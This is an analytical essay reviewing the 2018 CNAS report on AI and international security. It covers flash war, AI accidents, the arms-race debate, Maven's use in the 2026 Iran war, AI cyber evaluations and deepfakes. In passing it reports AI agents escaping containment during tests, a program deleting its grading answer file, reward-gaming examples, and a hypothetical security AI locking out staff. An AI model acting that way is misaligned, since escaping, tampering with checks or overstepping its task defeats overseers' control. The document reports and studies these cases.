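# The 2018 CNAS Report "Artificial Intelligence and International Security"

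## The report, its authors and its main premise

*Artificial Intelligence and International Security* surveys how artificial intelligence (AI) could change national security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, released it on 10 July 2018 as the second of three linked papers. The report's six authors look first at what governments and their enemies might do with AI, and then at how AI might affect jobs, politics and public trust in evidence.

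Michael Horowitz, the first of the six authors, was a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Paul Scharre directed the think tank's technology and national security programme and had earlier helped to write the US Defense Department's first policy on lethal autonomous weapons while working there. Gregory Allen was another adjunct fellow in Scharre's programme, and Kara Frederick worked there too. Edoardo Saravalle came from the programme on energy, economics and security, which may explain the report's long passage on illicit finance. The last author, Anthony Cho, later became a director for international economics at the National Security Council.

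The series contributed to a larger project, a task force on AI and national security that CNAS launched on 15 March 2018 to run for 18 months. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University chaired it, and Scharre was its executive director. In CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) of the launch briefing, Scharre says the task force aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI research, give federal agencies the contracts and staff they needed to use the technology, prepare for hostile uses such as Twitter bots and homemade drones, and keep American uses safe and lawful. He also wanted it to consider how the country would stay competitive through economic upheaval. Work compared AI to the Cold War space race and said that the United States should have a national AI agency.

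Scharre and Horowitz wrote the first paper in the CNAS series, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer dated 19 June that explains machine learning and its failures to officials. Work presents the series in the preface as the intellectual starting point for the task force. The third paper, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), followed on 25 July and deals with rivalry between states. Horowitz, Allen and Scharre wrote it with Elsa Kania, who had published a CNAS study of the Chinese military's AI plans the year before. Readers who cite *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* for its views on accidents or the balance of power usually want one of the other two papers.

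### What kind of document it is

Near the start of the July report, the authors warn that they offer "illustrative examples", not a complete list. They draw on other people's studies, news stories and existing government programmes. Their only original calculation matches estimates of automation by industry with the ages of American workers. They did not poll experts or attach numerical probabilities to their own expectations, and they dated few of them. The conclusion consists largely of six open questions and ends by saying that the choices of nations and individuals will determine the answers. A reader in 2026 can therefore check the direction of most claims but seldom their timing, and claims that AI "could" do something are hard to disprove.

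The first half covers direct uses of AI in cybersecurity, information security, financial statecraft, defence, intelligence, homeland security, diplomacy and humanitarian work. The sections are uneven. In the one on intelligence, the authors argue that AI helps spies to watch others but makes it harder for them to hide. Software can translate foreign audio, flag odd behaviour and map networks in more data than any staff could read. Facial recognition and leaked personal data make it harder for an officer to live under a false name, though the authors add that AI might one day create detailed backstories for people undercover. The section on homeland security mostly lists examples, including Coast Guard software that analyses the voices behind false distress calls and an assistant for firefighters that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory helped to build.

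The second half covers indirect effects, which are changes in the economy and society that later alter a country's security. Automation may put people out of work or hold down their wages, and those who lose out may turn to protest, nationalism or authoritarian leaders. Governments under that pressure may blame foreigners and provoke conflicts with them. National wealth affects security more directly, since no country can keep a leading military for long on a declining economy. The authors also worry that forged recordings and targeted propaganda could leave citizens without a common set of facts.

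### AI as an enabling technology

The series is based on the premise that AI is an enabling technology. Unlike a missile, which has one job, an enabling technology such as electricity has no particular job but improves many tools that do. The competition paper notes that electricity gave armed forces radio and radar, which changed how they fought, and electric detonators, which merely replaced burning fuses. The authors expect AI to have the same mix of effects. A new enabling technology can also change what a state needs in order to be strong. When the combustion engine made militaries dependent on oil, secure access to it became an element of national power.

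According to the authors, past industrial revolutions affected the balance of power in different ways. The First Industrial Revolution gave Britain a lead that took its rivals decades to close. The second produced many competitors and no dominant power. The third, which they date to the microprocessors and electronics of the late 1970s and early 1980s, let the United States pull further ahead with stealth aircraft and satellite-guided weapons. Because enabling technologies have led to such different outcomes, comparing AI with electricity is not enough to predict the balance of power. The authors instead consider whether the first country to master a technology can keep its lead (a first-mover advantage) and whether its institutions change enough to use the technology.

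"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" uses the Royal Navy as its example of an institution that did not change. Britain invented the aircraft carrier with HMS Furious, but because it already had the world's leading battleship fleet, its navy saw the new ship as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan, rising naval powers competing over the Pacific, saw that a carrier was a floating airfield. Within a generation, the battleship had lost its dominance, which the report generously estimates had lasted 500 years.

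What, then, would make a country strong in AI? The competition paper has six candidates, which the authors offer tentatively:

- **Data**, provided that it fits the task. A hoard of mobile phone records will not train a system to find objects in satellite pictures.
- **Talent**, so scarce in 2018 that new PhDs could often command $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- **Computing power**, which favours rich organisations when they build new systems.
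- **Organisations** with the people, training and incentives to put AI to use.
- **Cooperation between government and private firms**, where the authors gave China a significant edge.
- **Willingness to act**, since a country may restrict some uses of AI to protect privacy or other values.

How long a military lead in a technology lasts depends on whether the technology also has civilian uses. Image recognition has obvious commercial uses, so companies around the world have reason to develop it, and armies can obtain it soon afterwards. Software for managing a battle has few civilian buyers, so its inventor can keep it exclusive for longer. Stealth is the report's extreme case. It has only military uses, others found it very hard to copy, and it gave the United States a lead of a generation. AI is hard to place on this scale because it is partly hardware. Training a system takes expensive,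 specialised chips, but running a trained one took far less hardware in 2018. Researchers were also giving many trained models away online, so a system that was expensive to invent could be cheap to copy.

### Testing the comparison with electricity

Horowitz (2018) had set out much of this reasoning two months earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a *Texas National Security Review* article that called AI "the ultimate enabler". Because he also co-wrote the report, the article is not independent support, but it makes the argument more carefully. It applies his theory of "adoption capacity", in which the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much it disrupts the organisation that adopts it. Horowitz considers two scenarios. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, it spreads fast, gaps between armed forces narrow,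 and competition resembles the many-sided contest over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Countries that cannot stay ahead in quality may then try to compete on quantity. If the most important uses are purely military, the first to master them gains more, and the contest stays among powers such as the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz does not choose between the two scenarios, and the competition paper also leaves the question open.

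Horowitz is also more specific about disruption. Project Maven, a Defense Department programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job. The US military declined to fund a combat successor to the X-47B, a drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it autonomously. Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance in services where pilots of crewed aircraft have high status.

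The two papers disagree about the *levée en masse*, the mass conscription behind Napoleon's armies. The competition paper says the First Industrial Revolution "enabled" it, while Horowitz's May article gives it as an example of a change in warfare that did not come from technology. The May article is surely right, because France introduced the measure in 1793, when it had hardly begun to industrialise. The error does not refute the premise, but it shows how loosely the series handles its industrial revolutions.

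Ding and Dafoe (2021) accepted the comparison with electricity and put it to a harder test in *Engines of Power* by examining how electricity had changed armies and navies. They found that its effects came through many modest uses, such as searchlights, telegraphs and the central control of ships' guns, and through factories that could produce more arms. These effects also came late. Industry had dynamos in the 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns from a central director, and radar, which rests on a discovery of 1888, did not arrive until the Second World War. The US Navy took some fifteen years to absorb radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Contemporaries also predicted electricity's effects badly. Popular writers expected electric death rays, and Bradley Fiske, who played a leading part in electrifying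 the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness.

Ding and Dafoe draw on this history to propose what they call the industrial dependency hypothesis, that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They support it by comparing Britain and Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and built advanced electric mines, but the country had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans read its marching orders, and 100,000 Russian soldiers were taken prisoner. Ding and Dafoe also compare the two countries' submarines, a narrower technology, to rule out the explanation that Russia was simply backward. They find that the Russian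 navy was much closer to parity with the British in this area.

Ding and Dafoe use this argument against the idea that commercial technology makes militaries more equal. They quote Horowitz's first scenario as an example of that idea, though a footnote concedes that it is only one of his scenarios. They point out that buying a dynamo is not enough to electrify an army. On talent, the competition paper dwells on the salaries of top researchers, while Ding and Dafoe want a broad base of ordinary AI engineers who can adapt general models to particular military jobs. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

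Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case cannot support all of that. The submarine is also an imperfect control because it was partly an electrical product, and Russia depended on Germany for its submarines' diesel-electric engines. The 2050s date assumes that AI will spread at the pace of electricity, but Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that newer technologies have raised productivity sooner. Their view is also closer to CNAS's than it first looks. In the primer, Scharre and Horowitz also expect the AI revolution to take decades, and their carrier story is about use mattering more than invention. Ding has since written a book on a similar idea, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which looks beyond which state first introduced an innovation, according to the Elliott School's notice.

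The remaining dispute is over what follows from AI's commercial origins, and each side seems partly right. Software spreads quickly, but militaries probably take much longer to learn to fight with it. A state might download a trained model in an afternoon and spend ten years reorganising its forces around it. The point about foresight is a bigger problem for the July report. Fiske misjudged radio three decades after the dynamo, so a list of AI's uses drawn up less than ten years into the deep learning boom was likely to miss some important ones.

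### The narrow AI assumption

The authors were writing about "narrow" AI, meaning systems competent only at the task they were built for, a description that fit the field well in 2018. The best illustration in the primer is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It reached superhuman chess in four hours, but each game needed a separately trained version. Systems that learned a new task tended to lose the old one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The authors add in the July report that AI read poorly and lacked common sense, so understanding would remain the work of human analysts.

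Horowitz expected narrow applications to matter most to militaries for the next two decades and left artificial general intelligence outside the scope of his article. He cited a survey in which only half of AI researchers thought a machine would be able to write a bestselling book by 2049. Scharre and Horowitz qualified this view in their primer, where they called progress towards general-purpose systems a key uncertainty and mentioned a DeepMind agent that had just learned 30 different tasks in simulation.

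The assumption lasted much less than two decades. A single language model now writes software, translates, summarises long documents and answers questions about them, and developers run such models as agents, which pursue a goal through many steps on their own. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* (2026) opens with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during tests on cybersecurity tasks. These companies' main products are general-purpose models, and models of this kind can now break out of a test environment as well as draft a report. This range is evidence of generality, but an escape alone does not prove it, since the primer already describes a narrow program that deleted the answer file used to grade its performance.

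This change strengthens the comparison with electricity, because a general model is much closer than AlphaZero was to a current that anyone can plug into. But it weakens some of the report's arguments based on that comparison. The advice that data must match the task holds less firmly when a model trained on a vast mixture of text can do tasks for which nobody prepared it. The line between commercial and purely military AI also blurs, since a tool for managing battles can be built on the same model that an office uses. The secret data and the links to weapons and sensors are more likely to remain exclusive to the military.

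Copying a model also takes more resources than it used to, because the largest models need data centres to run as well as to train. Access to other people's machines is therefore now worth regulating. CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on such access on 16 November 2026, aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely.

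## Faster combat, accidents and racing between states

The gravest warning in the CNAS series is that AI could speed up war until people lose control of it. The argument is spread across three papers. The July report describes how AI could speed up combat, the primer explains how AI systems fail, and the competition paper warns that states may field unsafe systems because each fears being second.

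### From sorting data to acting alone

The first step described in CNAS's July report is modest. Software sorts the information from drones and small robotic sensors, which gather more than people can watch. The report gives the example of Project Maven's work on drone video. It says AI could later combine data from several intelligence sources and point people to whatever deserved a closer look, though a person would still have to work out what it meant.

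The report makes the same distinction for intelligence work. AI was expected to produce simple reports, eventually to summarise transcripts, and to connect scattered facts that people might miss. But it "will not replace human intelligence analysts" and would only take over their routine tasks. This prediction is unusually firm for the report, which mostly describes what AI "could" do.

"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" argues that as battles speed up and produce more information than people can process, commanders will need AI to follow events and pass orders quickly to soldiers and machines. They may also authorise some machines to take certain actions without waiting for approval. This is worrying because fast combat makes AI necessary, and AI makes combat faster still. According to the report, the effect is likely to be strongest where machines deal directly with other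 machines, as in cyberspace or radio jamming. One program could learn to jam a signal while another learned to get it through, each improving in response to the other. The report also predicts that AI will discover surprising tactics in simulation and design decoys that fool enemy sensors. Many of the other military uses it describes are more routine, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The passage ends by saying that humans may come to have less control over the conduct of war, which raises "profound questions" that it does not try to answer.

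In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) explained more fully than the series had why a commander who values control might give it up. He thought that, with the AI of the time, people and machines deciding together would make the best decisions, but machines alone would be faster. A state whose rival automates may therefore feel forced to follow, even if its decisions get worse. Robert Work had already asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster but bad decisions. If both sides automate, their forces could act faster than their leaders can decide, which would make a war harder to limit or stop. Some Chinese scholars call this point a "battlefield singularity". In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that reaching it might take several decades.

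### How AI systems fail

Speed matters more because, as Scharre and Horowitz explain in CNAS's primer, the machines are often unreliable. Their basic worry is brittleness. A system may perform superbly in the conditions it was built for, then fail suddenly when those conditions change, without detecting the change. War makes this worse because armed forces cannot simulate it realistically, so a flaw may first show up in battle. Scharre and Horowitz's remedy is a human supervisor who can step in, but faster combat takes away the time needed to do so.

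A system can also go wrong while doing exactly what its designers asked, if they gave it the wrong goal. One program learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it could never lose. Another, rewarded for points in a boat race, ignored the race and circled the same few targets. Scharre and Horowitz imagine a security program that must keep malicious software off a network. It might lock out the staff, since people often let such software in, or switch a computer off.

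Enemies can cause failures on purpose. Researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and made an image classifier read it as a 45-mile-an-hour sign, and others made a plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. An attacker without the target system's code can observe how the system behaves, train a local model to imitate it, and find an image that fools the copy. The same image can then fool the original. "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" warned that an adversary could make a machine mistake a tank for a school bus, or a school bus for a tank.

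People may also misread a machine that is working properly. The primer's examples are the 2009 Air France crash, which killed everyone on board, and a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on autopilot. Scharre and Horowitz attribute such accidents to a breakdown between human and machine, though observers tend to blame the operator. They consider armed forces especially exposed to these breakdowns because the person using a system seldom designed it or decided to buy it.

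### Knight Capital and the fear of a "flash war"

The primer's most striking example of speed is a 2012 accident at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. A fault in its trading software caused 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $460 million. At about $10 million a minute, the firm could have lost another $20 million or more while a manager called a colleague and explained the problem. Scharre and Horowitz stress that the algorithms were fairly simple and that such surprises do not require machine learning.

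"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" classifies Knight Capital under unpredictability rather than system accidents, which arise from interactions between parts or between systems. The firm's own software was at fault. Its example of programs reacting to each other is a pair of automated sellers on Amazon, which in 2011 drove the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93. Neither program has to be broken for this to happen. If one seller always charges 20 per cent more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1 per cent less than the first, the price rises by almost 19 per cent every round, even though each rule is reasonable on its own.

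Stock markets suffer from a costlier version, the flash crash, in which automated traders send prices plunging within moments. Regulators have responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. More than 1,200 tripped on a single day in 2015. The CNAS report warned that rival military systems, each seeking an advantage, could set each other off in the same way before anyone could intervene. Rivals keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test the two sides' systems together beforehand. As Scharre pointed out in 2021, states also have no equivalent of the market regulator that can impose a pause on everyone, so they would have to agree on one themselves. A 2018 Foreign Policy article, published two months after the July report, called the military equivalent a "flash war".

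The comparison with trading fits some kinds of fighting better than others. Trades are only messages, but physical war requires moving ships, fuel and ammunition. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 2025 interview, writes in a summary of it that logistics slow down physical war, while cyber operations already run at machine speed. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, where the July report predicts the pace will rise most. It could still spread from there, for instance if a state mistook a runaway exchange between networks for the start of an attack.

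### Why racing makes accidents likelier

CNAS's competition paper, in its one paragraph on the race to the bottom, argues that countries and companies may set aside safety and reliability concerns if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first to master AI will gain a large advantage. The paper also predicts a more intense contest than the Cold War space race, because that race had two contestants and AI has many, including private firms.

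Scharre's 2021 article gives a better example of the effects of haste. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case is evidence that haste leads armed forces to skip tests, with fatal results, but not that competition between states causes the haste.

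Scharre argues that military bureaucracies can rush weapons in a race with other states even though they are slow. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. He accepts that commanders want weapons they can trust, which gives militaries a reason not to rush.

None of the three papers fully explains how faster combat, accidents and racing would together affect strategic stability, the condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. The missing steps can be inferred. Racing puts more poorly tested systems into service, so accidents become more frequent. An accidental attack can look deliberate to the country it hits. If that country's forces also run at machine speed, its leaders have less time to find out whether it was, and if they fear losing the ability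 to respond, they have more reason to act at once. The danger comes from combining speed with unreliability, since a more reliable system would cause fewer false alarms and a slower one would leave time to correct them.

Recent writers on escalation have concentrated on the most extreme cases. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest danger lies in the race to general AI or in the uncertain period before anyone achieves it, and conclude that traditional arms control suits the technology badly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is closer to the CNAS series. It argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through arms racing and miscalculation. These are expert arguments,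 as nobody has a set of AI-driven crises from which to calculate a rate.

### The dispute over "arms race"

Several scholars objected to calling all this a race. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge, who argued that competition in research and adoption across whole economies "is not really an arms race". She feared that military language would lead to policies that sharpen rivalry and make conflict more likely. Before she co-wrote the competition paper, Elsa Kania had questioned the label in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, 2018), though she did not doubt that the great powers were competing militarily.

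In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), written before the CNAS series, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate hazards that could lead to cut corners and conflict, among other results. They are often cited on the same side, but they also thought the talk reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's declared ambition to lead.

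By 2021, Scharre had rejected the label "arms race". He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals. Normal growth is about 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have raised total spending by less than 1 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because AI cannot be counted the way battleships can, but it would have to be many times too low to change the conclusion. In the 2025 interview, according to Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

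Scharre's alternative is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and their responses may leave everyone worse off. His example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. He accepts that a contest in speed resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predator and prey evolve to outrun each other.

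The objection is right about the label, but most of the CNAS argument still holds, because a state that believes it is behind may skip a test even if it isn't spending heavily. Talk of a race can encourage that belief, so the series undermines its own advice by using such language. The competition paper warns of a race to the bottom, but also says that the United States "may very well be in a new space race" and has yet to have its "Sputnik moment". Less than a year later, an article in Foreign Affairs (2019), which CNAS lists among its publications, identified the perception of a race as the real danger. The language has remained in use since then. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes large technology companies promoting the contest with China in advertisements and congressional hearings, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen invoking it in an essay against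 AI safety regulation.

### The Iran war as a test

Project Maven provides the most direct test of the July report's expectations, because the report named it and armed forces have since used it in a major war. It began under Robert Work while he was at the Pentagon, according to Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead*. By April 2018 the Pentagon had started using its algorithms against the Islamic State, according to Defense One. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Maven was credited with supplying targeting information for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. By then it had grown from a tool for analysing video into the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software.

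The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Other AI systems may also have been involved, since the administration told a court that it had used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

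The first steps in the sequence have therefore largely happened, with AI sorting the data, cueing the humans and moving into command. But the rate of strikes does not prove that humans lost control. Planners presumably prepared much of the first day's list before the war, so the number of strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

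On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, reportedly killing between 150 and 175 people, most of them children. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible, as Klare notes. The US military had not formally accepted responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports.

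The cause is less certain. The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. It appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the findings it reports, in which AI is one cause among several. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* instead attributes the mistake to outdated intelligence about a nearby naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and warns that people now blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,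 as Outlook India reported in September 2026. In the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, a human made the final decision. The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and had not published the results by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem. If old records listed the school as part of a base, Maven could have recommended it while working as designed, and an officer could then have approved it. Both Palantir's statement and the complaint about relying too much on AI would be true. Scharre and Horowitz had allowed for this in the primer: "Even when AI systems work perfectly, accidents can still occur". On that reading, outdated data led to a failure in how people and the machine worked together at Minab. Nobody has reported that an enemy spoofed the system or that two sides' algorithms triggered each other.

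Minab also suggests a way human control could weaken that the July report did not emphasise. The report focused on the risk of machines acting without waiting for approval. If Bloomberg's sources are right, human approval can remain in place but lose much of its value, because people lack the time and staff to question what the software recommends. According to Erfan's summary, commanders relied on AI for work that had once taken analysts hours, after cuts to the office that protects civilians. The report's prediction that AI would aid analysts and not replace them would then look too confident, since it depended on governments continuing to employ the analysts.

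The war provides little evidence about the race to the bottom, because Iran was not a serious rival in AI. It is more relevant to the primer's prediction that governments would keep using AI before anyone had fixed its weaknesses, as they had with computers that hackers could break into. According to The Yeshiva World, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to check the intelligence.

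## Cyberattacks, propaganda, finance and jobs

Combat takes up a small part of the July report, which gives more space to computer security, propaganda, jobs and illicit finance. These passages include the report's most precisely dated forecast, which concerned forged recordings.

### Breaking into computers and repairing them

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines searched for flaws in each other's software while repairing their own. The machines ran mostly on hand-written rules, but they impressed the Defense Department enough for it to start a programme to scan and patch military systems automatically. The July report predicted that machine learning would go further. Fuzzing, an established way to find flaws, involves feeding a program slightly corrupted inputs until it fails. The changes are usually random, but a neural network can learn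 from earlier attempts which parts of a file are worth changing. CNAS notes that this helps both attackers and defenders.

*Artificial Intelligence and International Security* was more definite that AI would give small groups, or even individuals, the power to launch attacks that had once required a large company or a state. Amateurs were already assembling attacks from other people's code. AI would also automate the most effective kind of phishing, in which the attacker studies a victim and tailors a message to them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) supports this prediction with an experiment on 101 people. It found that 54 per cent of recipients clicked the link in emails that AI had researched and written. Emails by human experts were equally effective, while the rate for generic phishing emails was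 12 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested whether AI models can carry out a whole cyberattack by themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of AISI's simulated company networks from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route into it.

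AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

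The price fits the expectation about weaker attackers in the 2018 report, but the test conditions do not. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is therefore better evidence of what a developer, a government or a thief with an unprotected copy could do than of what an ordinary customer could do. Small groups are more likely to use freely downloadable models, since users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, a downloadable model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks would be available between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in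 capability.

Defenders also had a success on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a server. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Google's Wiz independently found both some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Many sites had gone offline as a precaution before the fixes were released.

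GPT-5.6 Sol helped experts find a serious flaw even though it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a model can give such help without being able to conduct an attack alone. How much it helped is disputed. OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do, whereas Calif said that its own knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Calif did get further than earlier experts. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers had noticed several worrying PHP bugs in 2024 but left them alone because they seemed impossible to exploit.

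Two teams found the flaws within weeks of each other, so others presumably could have found them too. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Whittaker concludes that the world largely averted a wave of hacked websites. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster doesn't settle the question, because the shutdowns and hurried repairs were meant to prevent one.

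On 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models.

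These attacks used no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect. This matches a less dramatic passage of the July report, which said that many attacks exploit old, well-known flaws that nobody has fixed. AI lets an attacker look for a forgotten password or an unprotected connection across many systems at once.

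*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more from AI for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a defensive program that makes a mistake can shut down the organisation it protects. The imaginary security program in the CNAS primer made this kind of mistake when it locked out the staff. The primer correctly predicted that AI would help both sides, but not that fear of such accidents might hold defenders back.

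### Forged recordings and targeted propaganda

In July 2018, forged audio and video, known as deep fakes, still seemed wrong even to untrained people. The report estimated that deep fakes were "likely less than five years away" from fooling them, which meant by July 2023. It also said that forgeries might fool experts and detection software within a few years.

The forecast about untrained people has held up well. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people judged correctly about 56 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Accuracy was 62 per cent for audio and 57 per cent for video. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time.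 Hany Farid is also the forensic expert whom the July report quotes on the "arms race" between forgers and detectors. The pooled studies cover forgeries of varying age and quality, so they cannot establish that the change came by July 2023.

The larger concern in "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" is that people would stop accepting recordings as proof. Its example is Watergate. After two years of investigative reporting, President Nixon still had enough support in the Senate to stay in office. He lost it after the release of tapes on which he approved a cover-up. The report argues that the tapes were undeniable because realistic forgery was then practically impossible. If anyone can forge a tape, a president can dismiss a real one, and people may fall back on whichever news source suits their side. The report calls this the "end of truth".

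The example of the Nixon tapes is weaker than it looks. Nixon's own recording system made them, and his lawyers surrendered them under a Supreme Court order, so he could hardly claim that his enemies had invented them. Tampering was possible even then, as one tape had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes. The tapes were convincing largely because their origin was known, and a recording with a documented history could still convince people today. The report mentions digital ledgers as a way to record where a file came from, but expresses doubt that such tools would be ready or convenient enough. Its concern applies best to anonymous clips on a phone, which have no documented history.

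*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. The experiments presented more than 15,000 American adults with reports of such scandals, followed by denials attributed to the politicians involved. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. Recordings therefore remained largely convincing, at least at the time of the experiments. People may have trusted video more than their ability to spot forgeries justified, in which case that trust could still fall.

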